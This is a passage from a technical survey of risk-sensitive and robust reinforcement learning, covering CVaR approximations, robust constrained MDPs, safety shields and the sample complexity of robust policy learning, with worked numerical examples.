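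The fair coin flips from the last section, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no discounting, show how large. At α = 1/2, with one flip left, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1. With two flips left, the possible totals are −2, 0, 0 and 2, each with probability 1/4. The lower two average −1 and the upper two average 1, so the two values do not change. Every earlier flip repeats this calculation, so the lower value stays at −1 however many flips there are.

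| Number of flips | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR | Lower value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 | −100 | −7.96 | −1 | 0 |

The adversary can force one flip to land tails, but afterwards the run is equally likely to be in a good-luck or a bad-luck substate. Evaluating static CVaR exactly requires tracking the adversary's remaining budget, which two substates can't record precisely enough.

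Lowering α does not close the gap. For α up to 1/2, the lower value of a long series of flips approaches −2(1 − α), so it never falls below −2. At α = 0.05 and 100 flips, the lower value is −1.9, while the true CVaR is about −20.5.

Strong discounting makes the lower value more accurate. With γ = 1/2, the return from an endless series of flips is uniform on [−2,2], and the lower value of −1 is exact. The two-state example has the same structure, so it is a favourable test. At higher discount factors, many small random rewards add up over a run, and the projection at each step discards most of their combined spread.

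The remedy that Achab and Neu suggest is to apply the distributional operator k times before each projection. As k grows, the gap shrinks towards 0. For 100 coin flips at α = 1/2, the results are:

| Steps between projections | Lower value |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 10 | −5.28 |
| 50 | −7.33 |
| 100 | −7.96 |

Even ten steps recover only about two thirds of the true figure. Coin flips also take unusually little computation, because many sequences have the same total. In general, k steps can produce 2(|S||A|)ᵏ atoms before the projection, which brings back the growth the projection was meant to prevent.

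### Which changes the lower value covers

If the deployment environment behaves like one of the permitted kernels started in a bad-luck substate, the mean return is at least the lower value. From that substate, a transition can be up to 1/α times as likely as under P. The same cap applies to the trajectory as a whole, so an adversary that uses the full factor on one step cannot make any later transition more likely than under P.

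The guarantee does not cover every reweighting within the cap, as the gap for three coins shows. A planner who needs protection against all of them has to compute the static CVaR.

The guarantee also does not cover an arbitrary new kernel, even one that differs only moderately from P. If the chance that a roll leads to state 1 in the two-state example rises permanently from 0.5 to p, the mean return from state 1 under the policy that always rolls becomes 3 − 2p. This mean drops below the lower value of 1.5 once p exceeds 0.75, which is only 1.5 times the nominal probability, although 1/α is 2. With coins that land tails 60% of the time, the mean falls below −1 from the sixth flip onwards. The permitted kernels K also cannot include a transition that P excludes.

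Robust dynamic programming with a rectangular set is the better choice against these kinds of errors, while the lower value is more useful for comparing policies under a model the planner already trusts.

### Breaking ties between optimal policies

Selecting the action with the highest CVaR in each state can miss the best static CVaR, as the earlier coin example showed. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, it can also miss the nested optimum when the planner updates whole return distributions. A similar problem arises with two values, because the action with the best lower value may have a much worse upper value, and the lower values of earlier states depend on both values.

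Achab and Neu avoid the conflict by restricting control to what they call a balanced MDP, in which every policy has the same expected return. The averaging property then fixes one value once the other is known:

Q₂(s,a) = [V*(s) − αQ₁(s,a)] / (1 − α),

where V* is the optimal value function. The action with the highest lower value is now also the action with the lowest upper value. Any MDP can be reduced to a balanced one by solving it in the ordinary way and then deleting every action that is not optimal. In practice, the method is therefore a way to break ties among policies that are already optimal on average.

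The safe operator assigns each next state t the values

V₁(t) = maxₐ Q₁(t,a) and V₂(t) = minₐ Q₂(t,a).

It then collects the returns r + γV₁(t) and r + γV₂(t), sorts them, and takes the mean of the worst fraction α as the new Q₁(s,a). The risky operator swaps the maximum and the minimum. Both operators are γ-contractions. The safe operator's fixed point is the highest lower value that any policy attains, and the risky operator's is the lowest. In each case, a single deterministic policy attains the fixed point in every state. Each round takes |S|²|A| log|S| operations, in addition to computing V*.

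Moving the two values of t closer together without changing their mean never lowers the average of the worst fraction of returns at an earlier state, because the lower of the two returns through t enters that fraction first. The adversary's problem was easy for the same reason.

Achab and Neu tested the algorithms on the two-state process, which is balanced, with 20 rounds for each task and α = 1/2. Because γ is 1/2, 20 rounds reduce any initial error by a factor of about a million. The fixed points, with the lower value first, are:

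| | Stay in state 1 | Roll in state 1 | Stay in state 2 | Roll in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe control | 2, 2 | 1.5, 2.5 | 4, 4 | 3.5, 4.5 |
| Risky control | 1.75, 2.25 | 1.5, 2.5 | 3.75, 4.25 | 3.5, 4.5 |

Safe control selects Stay in both states, which gives a guaranteed return, and risky control selects Roll. This confirms that the algorithms find the right policies in a case where the answer is obvious. This is the paper's only experiment, and it uses a table of values and a known kernel.

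The two tasks are not fully symmetric. Risky control can be written as a linear program because it minimises over both the policy and the kernel, whereas safe control is a max-min problem. The linear program is mainly of theoretical interest because it has one constraint for each combination of state, action and admissible ordering of the returns. There are 6 such orderings with two states and about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ with ten.

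The main limitation, as Achab and Neu acknowledge, is that the MDP must be balanced. In the talk *Robustness via distributional dynamic programming*, Achab (2022) called this assumption "shocking" and listed finding a natural class of balanced problems as an open task. Small changes in reward can also break exact ties. If the reward for Stay in state 1 drops from 1 to 0.99, always staying there is worth 1.98, while rolling is still worth 2. The first stage then deletes Stay in that state, and the best lower value left is 1.5. This raises the average value by 0.02 but reduces the lower value by 0.48. Treating near-ties as ties would avoid this, but the equation that links the two values would no longer hold exactly. Achab and Neu suggest a weaker condition for safe control, that the action with the highest lower value should also have the lowest upper value, but leave it to future work.

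Even among policies with exactly equal mean returns, the safest policy by this measure can have the worse CVaR over the whole episode. Suppose a fair coin either ends the episode with a return of 0 or leads to a choice between two options, each with a mean return of 1. Option A pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Option B pays −8.5 with probability 0.05 and 1.5 otherwise. At α = 1/2, the lower value is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so safe control selects B. Before the coin flip, the method assigns both plans a lower value of 0, but the true CVaR of the whole episode is 0 with A and −0.425 with B. The method misses this difference because B's lower value averages the rare large loss with ordinary outcomes.

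### More atoms, and learning from samples

The projection predates the two-value method. The doctoral thesis *Ranking and Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Achab, 2020) used the least-squares projection onto N equally weighted atoms and reported that the largest error between the computed and true quantiles shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A test on two states with uniform returns agreed with this rate. The error can be much larger when the distribution has gaps. For example, if a return is 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, and N is 101, one slice contains both outcomes. Its atom lies at 0.7, so the largest error is 0.7. The average error across quantiles is still small because only one slice is wrong.

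The thesis also adapts the method to an unknown kernel. A single observed transition shows only one possible successor, so the learner cannot sort all the possible returns. The algorithm therefore keeps running estimates of the probability that the next state's return lies at or below each atom, and uses them to decide how much of each atom belongs to each slice.

For larger problems, Achab, Alami and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional deep Q-learning with CVaR regression*, trained neural networks to predict slice means. They compared two such algorithms with DQN and QR-DQN on four small control tasks, using ten atoms, and tested one of the two on three Atari games. Their stated goal was to maximize expected return, and they reported rewards per episode or game scores. These experiments therefore give no evidence that the networks' lower atoms help an agent avoid bad outcomes.

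Switching between equally good policies can keep the computed distributions from converging. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Achab, Alami et al., 2023) avoids this by keeping only the randomness of the next transition and replacing everything after it with its mean. The target distribution for a state and action is then that of r(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′), with s′ drawn from P. This target is the same whichever optimal action the agent takes next, and the operator is a γ-contraction for control as well as for evaluation. In a two-state process where every policy is optimal, the one-step method converged but the categorical method behind C51 did not. The sample-based version also converges with probability 1, and its proof does not require a unique optimal policy, as the earlier proof for the categorical method did. On three Atari games, with three training runs per setting, it performed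 about as well as C51.

The one-step distribution leaves out risk that builds up over time. For 100 coin flips, it contains only −1 and +1, so its CVaR at level 1/2 is −1, which equals the two-value method's lower value.

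## Adding constraints that must hold in the worst case

The methods so far judge a policy by a single number, such as a mean, a CVaR or a robust value. Some demands don't fit into one number. The operator of a delivery robot may want as many deliveries as possible while the chance of entering a hazardous area stays below 10%, however many deliveries a riskier route would add. A constrained MDP expresses this by adding a cost function c and a limit b to the usual model:

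max over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … ], subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + … ] ≤ b

There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

### Three kinds of limit

Suppose an episode costs 1 if the robot enters the hazardous area and 0 otherwise, and a policy enters it with probability 0.08 under the nominal model. The expected cost is then 0.08, which meets a limit of 0.10. If the distribution of episodes at deployment can differ from the nominal one by a total variation distance of up to 0.05, an adversary can move 0.05 of probability from safe episodes to hazardous ones. This raises the expected cost to 0.13, which exceeds the limit. To meet the limit under every distribution within that distance, the policy would need to enter the area with probability at most 0.05 under the nominal model.

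The example applies the error to whole episodes. An error of 0.05 at every step increases the risk far more. If the nominal risk of 0.08 is spread evenly over ten steps, the adversary can raise it to 0.45.

A limit on the CVaR of cost restricts how much of the cost can fall on a few episodes. Because high costs are bad, the CVaR at level α is now the mean of the highest fraction α of costs. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the robot's episodes includes all the hazardous ones and a few safe ones, and its mean cost is 0.8. A policy that incurs a cost of 0.08 in every episode has the same expected cost, but its CVaR is only 0.08. As with returns, the limit also applies to the expected cost under every model that makes no episode more than 1/α times (here ten times) as likely as the nominal model does, but it does not cover hazards that the nominal model excludes.

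### One kernel and one multiplier

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to charge the agent for its cost. With V_r and V_c for the expected reward and cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π,λ) = V_r(π) − λ[ V_c(π) − b ]

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. A multiplier method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price, which goes up when the cost exceeds the limit and down when it doesn't. For every λ, the highest L is at least the best reward of any policy that meets the limit. If the lowest of these upper bounds equals that best reward, strong duality holds.

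In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse a two-state process that can represent a machine in need of maintenance. Each step at work gives a reward of 1. Each step in maintenance gives no reward but adds 1 to a maintenance total, and the machine then returns to work. At work, the action Run keeps the machine there, while the action Service sends it to maintenance with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves it at work. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the discounted maintenance total must be at least 0.1. This is equivalent to giving each maintenance step a cost of −1 and requiring the discounted total cost to be at most −0.1.

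Suppose first that p is known to be 0.5. Each step adds 1 to either the reward or the maintenance total, so the two discounted sums add up to 2 under every policy. If λ is below 1, the best policy always chooses Run, and if λ is above 1, it always chooses Service. At λ = 1, every policy scores 1.9. The best reward that meets the requirement is also 1.9, which the planner gets by choosing Service 21% of the time, so strong duality holds. Setting λ = 1 does not identify this policy, but a method that alternates between always choosing Run and always choosing Service can average how often the two policies visit each state. With a single kernel, there is always a policy whose visit frequencies match that average.

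### When reward and cost have different worst cases

A robust constrained MDP replaces the kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒫. In the form that Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, use, the reward and the cost each have their own worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … ], subject to max over P in 𝒫 of E[ c₀ + γc₁ + … ] ≤ b

The Lagrangian now adds up returns from different kernels. No single MDP has this sum as its value, so the robust Bellman update cannot maximise it.

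For the machine, suppose p can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The reward is lowest at p = 0.25, where Service usually takes the machine out of work, but the maintenance total is lowest at p = 0.75, where Service usually fails.

| Share of Service | Worst-case reward | Worst-case maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 42% | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The 42% policy is optimal, but no value of the multiplier λ gives it the highest score. The lowest upper bound occurs at λ ≈ 2.45, where the two extreme policies both score 1.755 and the optimal one scores 1.727. For smaller λ the best policy never chooses Service, and for larger λ it always does. A multiplier method can therefore return a policy that violates the requirement or one whose reward is 16% below what is attainable. Ma and colleagues print the requirement as 1, which no policy can meet, but their formulas give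 this gap when it is 0.1.

Averaging the extremes no longer helps. If the operator drew a policy at the start of each episode, "always Service" with probability 0.45 and "never Service" otherwise, the requirement would hold exactly and the reward would be 1.755. To reproduce this mixture, a single policy would have to choose Service 37% of the time if p is 0.25 and 42% if p is 0.75, so no single policy can reproduce it for both values. According to Ma and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues restored strong duality in 2024 by allowing such draws between deterministic policies. Allowing them changes the problem, because 55% of episodes would then include no maintenance. That may be acceptable for the average over a large fleet, but less so for a single machine.

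Even with the right multiplier, a gradient method can fail to find the best policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno et al., 2024) constructs problems with only two kernels, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. A small policy change that improves the objective under one kernel harms the constraint under the other. The two gradients cancel, so a method that follows their sum stops at a policy whose Lagrangian is worse than the best by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), or 1.69 at γ = 0.9.

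Kitamura and colleagues proposed a method that avoids the sum. It sets a target for the objective, measures how far the policy misses the target and each limit, and reduces only the largest miss. An outer search then adjusts the target. They published a proof that this finds a near-optimal policy, but withdrew it in an erratum because the largest miss can have several local minima. The erratum also reports that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, which make planning easy when there are no constraints. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can therefore find a near-optimal policy for every such problem.

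In Fuz-RL, Wan and colleagues replace the search for worst kernels with a weighted average over several levels of disturbance, giving more weight to bad values. They prove that this is equivalent to the robust constrained problem if the distributions behind the weights include the worst kernel for the reward and the worst one for the cost. This condition is demanding because the method avoids computing those kernels. Fuz-RL also updates its policy with a multiplier, so the duality gap can still affect it.

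### Improving one quantity at a time

Ma and colleagues dropped the multiplier. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), extends an earlier one called CRPO, which improves the reward while all constraints hold and otherwise improves a violated constraint. Near a limit, CRPO can switch back and forth without keeping track of the best acceptable policy. RRPO adds a moving target for the reward. In each round it does the following:

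1. Estimate the robust values of the current policy for the reward and for every constraint, each under its own worst kernel.
2. If a constraint misses its limit by more than a tolerance δ, adjust the policy to improve that constraint.
3. If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the target, adjust the policy to improve the reward.
4. If neither applies, save the policy as the current answer and set the target to its reward.

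Each adjustment multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s,a)/(1 − γ)), where Q is the action's robust value for the chosen quantity and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two equally likely actions whose values differ by 1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the better action's probability rises to 52.5%. Opposing gradients cannot cancel because each adjustment uses only one quantity. However, step 4 of the main pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged. If implemented as written with exact estimates, the search would stop at the first acceptable policy, so a working version also has to raise the reward in this step, as CRPO does.

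The convergence proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst kernel. After T rounds, the expected loss of reward is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between two kernels of the set at any state and action. The policy may also violate each constraint by up to δ, which has the same form. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of the c term takes 10,000 rounds and 100 million samples.

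More training does not reduce the c term, which can be large. In the proof, δ has to exceed 2ℓc/(1 − γ)², where ℓ measures how much the visited states change when the kernel changes. If ℓ is 1 and γ is 0.99, as γ is in the experiments, then c = 0.005 already makes this threshold 100, the highest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues added the term after a public review exposed an error in an earlier proof. They also acknowledge that plain CRPO, which ignores model error, should satisfy a similar bound. The theory therefore does not show that RRPO is safer than CRPO, so the argument that it is safer depends on experiments.

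RRPO and CRPO were first trained on a four-by-six grid without slipping, then tested on slippery ground. The grid had a short route past obstacles and a longer, safe one. RRPO learned the longer route and CRPO the short one. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. Both algorithms reached the goal at the nominal gravity of 0.0025, and RRPO incurred much less cost when gravity rose to 0.003. In a third test, on a simulated running robot with an energy limit, a robust method without constraints scored highest but exceeded the limit. Among the methods that stayed within it, RRPO outperformed one with a multiplier. The results are curves of reward and cost, which do not show how many individual runs exceeded a limit.

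### Training against one shared adversary

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, kept the multipliers and trained an explicit adversary alongside the policy. In each round, they update the policy several times to lower the weighted sum of the objective and the constraint costs under the current kernel. The adversary then moves the kernel within the uncertainty set to raise the same sum, and the multipliers increase for costs above their limits. In mirror descent, each step also carries a penalty for moving far from the current policy, measured here by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty leads to exponential updates like those of RRPO.

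With exact values and gradients, the robust Lagrangian approaches its optimum at a rate of 1/T. With sampled data, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for RRPO. However, the constraint guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, it bounds only the average cost over all rounds of training, so a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.2 can be offset by another that stays 0.2 below it. It doesn't bound the cost of any single policy, including the final one. Second, it holds only under the kernels the adversary chose, which are bad for the weighted sum but not necessarily for each cost. For the machine, the adversary minimises the reward plus λ times the maintenance total. While λ is below 1, it picks p = 0.25, where the requirement is easiest to meet.

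The proof assumes that, for every kernel, some policy stays strictly within all limits. Bossens and Nitanda infer from this that there is no duality gap, which is correct for a single kernel. The machine example satisfies the same condition but still has a gap when reward and maintenance have separate worst cases. The result for sampled data also requires a small uncertainty set. With γ = 0.9, one constraint and two actions, the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities can sum to at most about 0.0001, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify.

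The experiments used much larger sets. In Cartpole, a cart has to balance a pole while its average speed stays under a limit. Bossens and Nitanda tested the trained policies in 176 combinations of distortion level and direction, and subtracted a large penalty from the return for any average cost above the limit. The table compares their method with and without the adversary:

| Training | Mean return | Mean after penalty | Lowest after penalty |
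|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, no adversary | 37.3 | 35.5 | 8.6 |
| 20,000 steps, adversary | 34.7 | 34.3 | 25.3 |
| 200,000 steps, no adversary | 42.5 | 36.1 | −17.8 |
| 200,000 steps, adversary | 39.5 | 37.3 | 12.3 |

The adversary reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and longer training worsened both versions' results in the worst environment. In an inventory task, every algorithm broke the constraint. After 16,000 steps, the best algorithms had costs between 2 and 3 against a limit of 0, and after 400,000 steps, training with an adversary did not help. The limit may have been impossible to meet, in which case the theorem does not apply.

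### Blocking unsafe actions during learning

RRPO and mirror descent both let the agent try unsafe policies while it learns. A shield instead restricts the agent's choices at every step. Building earlier shields required knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield from sampled transitions, for requirements such as "the probability of ever entering the hazardous area is at most 0.10".

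The first stage uses the samples to compute an interval for each transition probability. The intervals are wide enough to contain all the true values simultaneously with, say, 95% confidence. For each state, a robust Bellman update then computes the lowest risk of a later violation that the agent can guarantee against every transition kernel within the intervals.

During learning, the shield tracks a violation budget, which starts at 0.10. At each step the agent proposes a probability for each action and a new budget for each possible next state, which must be no lower than the guaranteed risk there. The shield permits the proposal if the expected new budget, under the worst kernel, does not exceed the current one. Suppose the robot can take a short route, with a hazard probability between 0.03 and 0.13, or a detour, with a hazard probability between 0 and 0.05. Always taking the short route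 would exceed the budget in the worst case. The shield allows the robot to take it with probability up to 0.625, because 0.625 × 0.13 + 0.375 × 0.05 = 0.10. A shield that used the short route's midpoint estimate of 0.08 would allow the robot to take that route every time.

The agent can also divide the budget unevenly between possible next states. If the next state is A or B with probability 1/2 each, and B has a completely safe continuation, the agent can assign a budget of 0.20 to A and 0 to B. This lets the shield be nearly as permissive as possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe for all kernels within the intervals. Under mild conditions, some permitted policy earns almost as much reward as any safe policy.

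Shielding's guarantee holds during and after learning at the chosen confidence level, whereas RRPO's guarantee covers only the policy it returns. Shielding avoids the conflict between two worst cases because only the safety requirement must hold in the worst case. The agent learns its reward in the actual environment, and nothing protects that reward against model error.

Narrowing the intervals takes a lot of data. With 1,000 possible transitions and 95% overall confidence, an action that never led to the hazard in 100 trials still has an upper bound of about 0.10, which uses up the whole budget. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.011. Samples alone can never rule out an unseen transition, so the method requires either a known set of possible transitions or an assumed minimum probability for every possible transition.

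Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety probability wherever they could be built. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to reach that probability. A shield based on point estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the required probability with small and moderate samples. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so a violation rate slightly above the limit would be hard to detect.

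The guarantee does not cover collecting the samples. In these tests, the samples came from a simulator, where dangerous actions do no harm. The intervals also reflect only sampling error, so a designer who expects the dynamics to shift has to widen them, which makes the shield block more actions.

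## How much data a robust policy needs

A learner that estimates the nominal kernel from too few observed transitions may choose the wrong policy. The sample complexity of a robust problem is the number of transitions needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. It depends on the shape and radius of the uncertainty set, and on whether the learner can choose which states to observe.

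### Sampling any state from a simulator

In the easiest setting, a simulator returns a random next state for any state and action on request. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses a method that draws the same number of samples for every state and action, treats the observed frequencies as the nominal kernel, and runs robust value iteration. The analysis assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular with radius ρ.

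For an ordinary MDP, the required number of samples is

N₀ = |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, which all the rates below also omit. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can manage with fewer on every problem. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the highest possible value, N₀ is a billion, or a million for each state and action.

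For a total variation set, Shi and colleagues prove that the number is only

N₀ · (1 − γ) / max{1 − γ, ρ}

and give a lower bound of the same order for small ε. At ρ = 0.2, the learner in the example needs 50 million samples, a twentieth of N₀. At no radius does it need more than N₀.

A robust policy needs fewer samples here because the adversary can send probability ρ to the worst state at every step. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest robust state values. An agent in the best state earns at most 1 more on the current step than an agent in the worst state, and the adversary limits its later advantage to (1 − ρ)R, discounted by γ. Therefore R ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)R, which limits R to 4.8 in the example, compared with 100 without an adversary. A smaller gap makes an average over sampled next states less noisy, so fewer samples are enough.

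This comparison uses the same absolute error for both problems. If the process has an inescapable fail state with no reward, all robust values lie between 0 and 4.8, and an error of 1 is about a fifth of that range. Getting within 1% of the highest possible robust value requires an ε of 0.048. The formula then gives about 22 billion samples, 22 times as many as the ordinary problem needs for the same relative accuracy.

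### Why rare events make other sets expensive

The chi-squared divergence of p from q is Σ q(i)[1 − p(i)/q(i)]². As with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the adversary can only reweight successors that are already possible. If a step leads to a crash with nominal probability b, a chi-squared adversary with radius ρ can raise this probability to b + √(ρb(1 − b)). At ρ = 1, a crash probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.0101, and one of 0.0004 becomes 0.0204. Because the adversary magnifies the difference between these very small probabilities, the learner has to distinguish them. Under total variation with radius 0.2, the same two probabilities become 0.2001 and 0.2004, and the difference hardly matters.

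A rough calculation shows the effect on the sample size. After n samples, the estimate of b is off by about √(b/n). The worst-case crash probability is about √(ρb), so its error is about ½√(ρ/n), however rare the crash is. If this worst-case probability is close to 1 − γ, an error in it changes the state's value by on the order of 1/(1 − γ)² times that error. Keeping the change below ε therefore takes on the order of ρ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples for each state and action. In the ordinary problem, the estimate of a crash probability near 1 − γ is off by only about √((1 − γ)/n), which gives the smaller rate N₀.

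Shi and colleagues proved that when the radius ρ is near 1, the chi-squared problem needs 1/(1 − γ) times the N₀ samples that an ordinary MDP needs, or 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) gives sharper rates for other radii. The requirement is N₀ for ρ up to about (1 − γ)², at most N₀√ρ/(1 − γ) from there to ρ = 1, and N₀ρ/(1 − γ) above 1. Lower bounds match the first and last rates. In the middle range, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99.

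The data requirement for KL sets behaves similarly, but it also depends on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability of the nominal kernel. Early bounds for these sets grew exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, November 2026) gives upper bounds without this growth and the first lower bounds that cover every radius. If p_min is at least 1 − γ, the rates equal the chi-squared ones up to ρ = 1, then rise as N₀e^ρ/(1 − γ) until ρ reaches log(1/p_min). The upper and lower bounds again match at both ends and differ by a factor of at most 10 in between.

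The table shows what these rates give for γ = 0.99, as multiples of N₀:

| Uncertainty set, radius 0.2 | Enough samples | Necessary samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared | 45 | 20 |
| KL, p_min = 0.05 | 45 | 20 |

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is wider for much rarer transitions. If p_min is 0.00001, the upper bound for the KL set is about 45,000 N₀ and the lower bound is about 40 N₀, so it is still unknown how much data such transitions require.

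When ρ reaches log(1/p_min), which is 3.0 for p_min = 0.05, the KL adversary can put all the probability on any single possible successor. The robust value then depends only on which successors are possible. A learner has to see each of them once, which takes about |S||A|/p_min samples, or 20,000 in the example, regardless of ε. Just below this radius, the robust value still depends on the exact probabilities, and the learner needs about 2,000 N₀ samples.

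An uncertainty set can need more data than another while protecting against fewer changes. The total variation distance is at most half the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a total variation set of radius 0.23 contains the chi-squared set of radius 0.2. Yet the total variation set needs hundreds of times fewer samples. The damage its adversary does depends little on the details of the nominal kernel, so the learner can estimate those details less precisely.

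### Q-learning and long-run averages

Robust value iteration stores the estimated kernel, which has |S|²|A| entries. Q-learning stores only the |S||A| action values and updates one after each transition, moving Q(s,a) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). In a robust problem this target is wrong because the observed s′ comes from the nominal kernel, not the worst one. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct the target for total variation sets. If the observed next state has a high enough value, their algorithm replaces it with a fixed low-value state before the update. This reproduces the adversary's best move without estimating the kernel.

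In the version revised in October 2026, the algorithm needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many simulator samples as the best rate for total variation requires. Ordinary Q-learning has the same extra factor, and there it is unavoidable. Jiao and Li expect it to be unavoidable in the robust case too, but have not proved this. Their ε is the error in the action values, and a policy that acts on those values can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

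The algorithm can also learn from a single long trajectory under a fixed behaviour policy. The main term of the bound then has 1/μ in place of |S||A|, where μ is the smallest long-run share of steps spent on any state-action pair. A pair that occurs once in a million steps therefore makes the bound a thousand times larger than in the simulator example, and a pair that never occurs makes it infinite.

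For the long-run average reward, the discount factor drops out, and the spread of the function u(s), which measures the benefit of starting in s, takes over the role of 1/(1 − γ). Let H₀ be the difference between the highest and lowest u(s) under the nominal kernel, and H_ρ the same difference in the robust problem. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, proved in August that total variation sets require

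(|S||A|/ε²) · min{H₀, H_ρ} samples if ε is above about ρH₀, and

(|S||A|/ε²) · (min{H₀, H_ρ} + ρH_ρ²) samples if ε is smaller.

Lower bounds match both rates. The two cases arise because the best robust average is at most ρH₀ below the best nominal one. If the allowed error is larger than ρH₀, the learner can ignore the adversary and solve the nominal problem.

When every state and action has the full radius ρ, H_ρ is at most 1/ρ by the same argument that limited R, so the extra term ρH_ρ² is at most H_ρ. Yang and colleagues also allow smaller radii for some states and actions, and H_ρ can then be much larger than 1/ρ. If both spreads are 50 and the largest radius is 0.2, the small-error rate is 550|S||A|/ε², 11 times the ordinary one.

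This result assumes that the process has a single group of recurring states under every policy and every kernel in the set. In September, Lu, Chen and Si replaced this assumption with the weaker conditions described earlier for average rewards. Their analysis covers KL and total variation sets, among others, and both kinds of rectangularity. Their upper bound on the data needed to find a policy is |S||A|H_ρ²/(p_min²ε²), and they give no matching lower bound.

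### Learning only in the training environment

Many learners have no simulator that can start from any state, so they begin each episode in a given state, act, and observe what follows. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2026) shows that robust learning can be impossible in this setting, no matter how much data the learner collects.

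The counterexample has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. Episodes last three steps and start in the good state, which the agent never leaves under the nominal kernel. In the bad state, one action returns the agent to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. Two candidate environments differ only in which action has probability p.

A total variation adversary can move the agent to the bad state with probability ρ, so the robust value depends on the agent's action there. But the agent never visits the bad state in training, so it cannot learn which action is better. With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, choosing the wrong action lowers the robust value by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Choosing at random loses 0.035 in both environments, and no learner can guarantee a smaller loss in both. With a simulator, the learner could sample the bad state directly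 and find out which action is better.

The learner still needs exponentially many episodes to study the bad state if the nominal kernel leads there with probability 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For H = 30, it would visit the state about once in a billion episodes.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is 0. The worst-state term in the earlier formula for total variation sets then vanishes, leaving 1 − ρ times a CVaR that depends only on successors that occur in training. The assumption also removes the difficulty with states that are possible but very rare. The adversary can make a transition at most 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely, and the factor 1 − ρ cancels this increase, so no trajectory counts for more than its nominal probability.

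An inescapable fail state with zero reward satisfies the assumption. Lu, Zhong and colleagues apply the assumption to a shop whose stock control enters a permanent emergency state once unfilled orders pass a threshold. The assumption fails in the counterexample because an agent in the bad state can still recover. The assumption therefore excludes problems in which the robust policy must recover from a state that never appears in training.

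Under this assumption, their algorithm estimates the kernel from its own experience and adds a bonus to the robust values of actions it has rarely tried, which makes it explore them. It finds a policy within ε of the best after about

min{H, 1/ρ} · H²|S||A|/ε²

episodes. With H = 100, ρ = 0.2, ε = 1 and 1,000 state–action pairs, this is 50 million episodes, compared with a billion for ρ = 0. The saving over the ordinary problem is the same as with a simulator. For chi-squared sets, which cannot add new successors, *ORVIT* (2025) likewise reports a rate for interactive learning that grows linearly with the radius, as simulator rates do.

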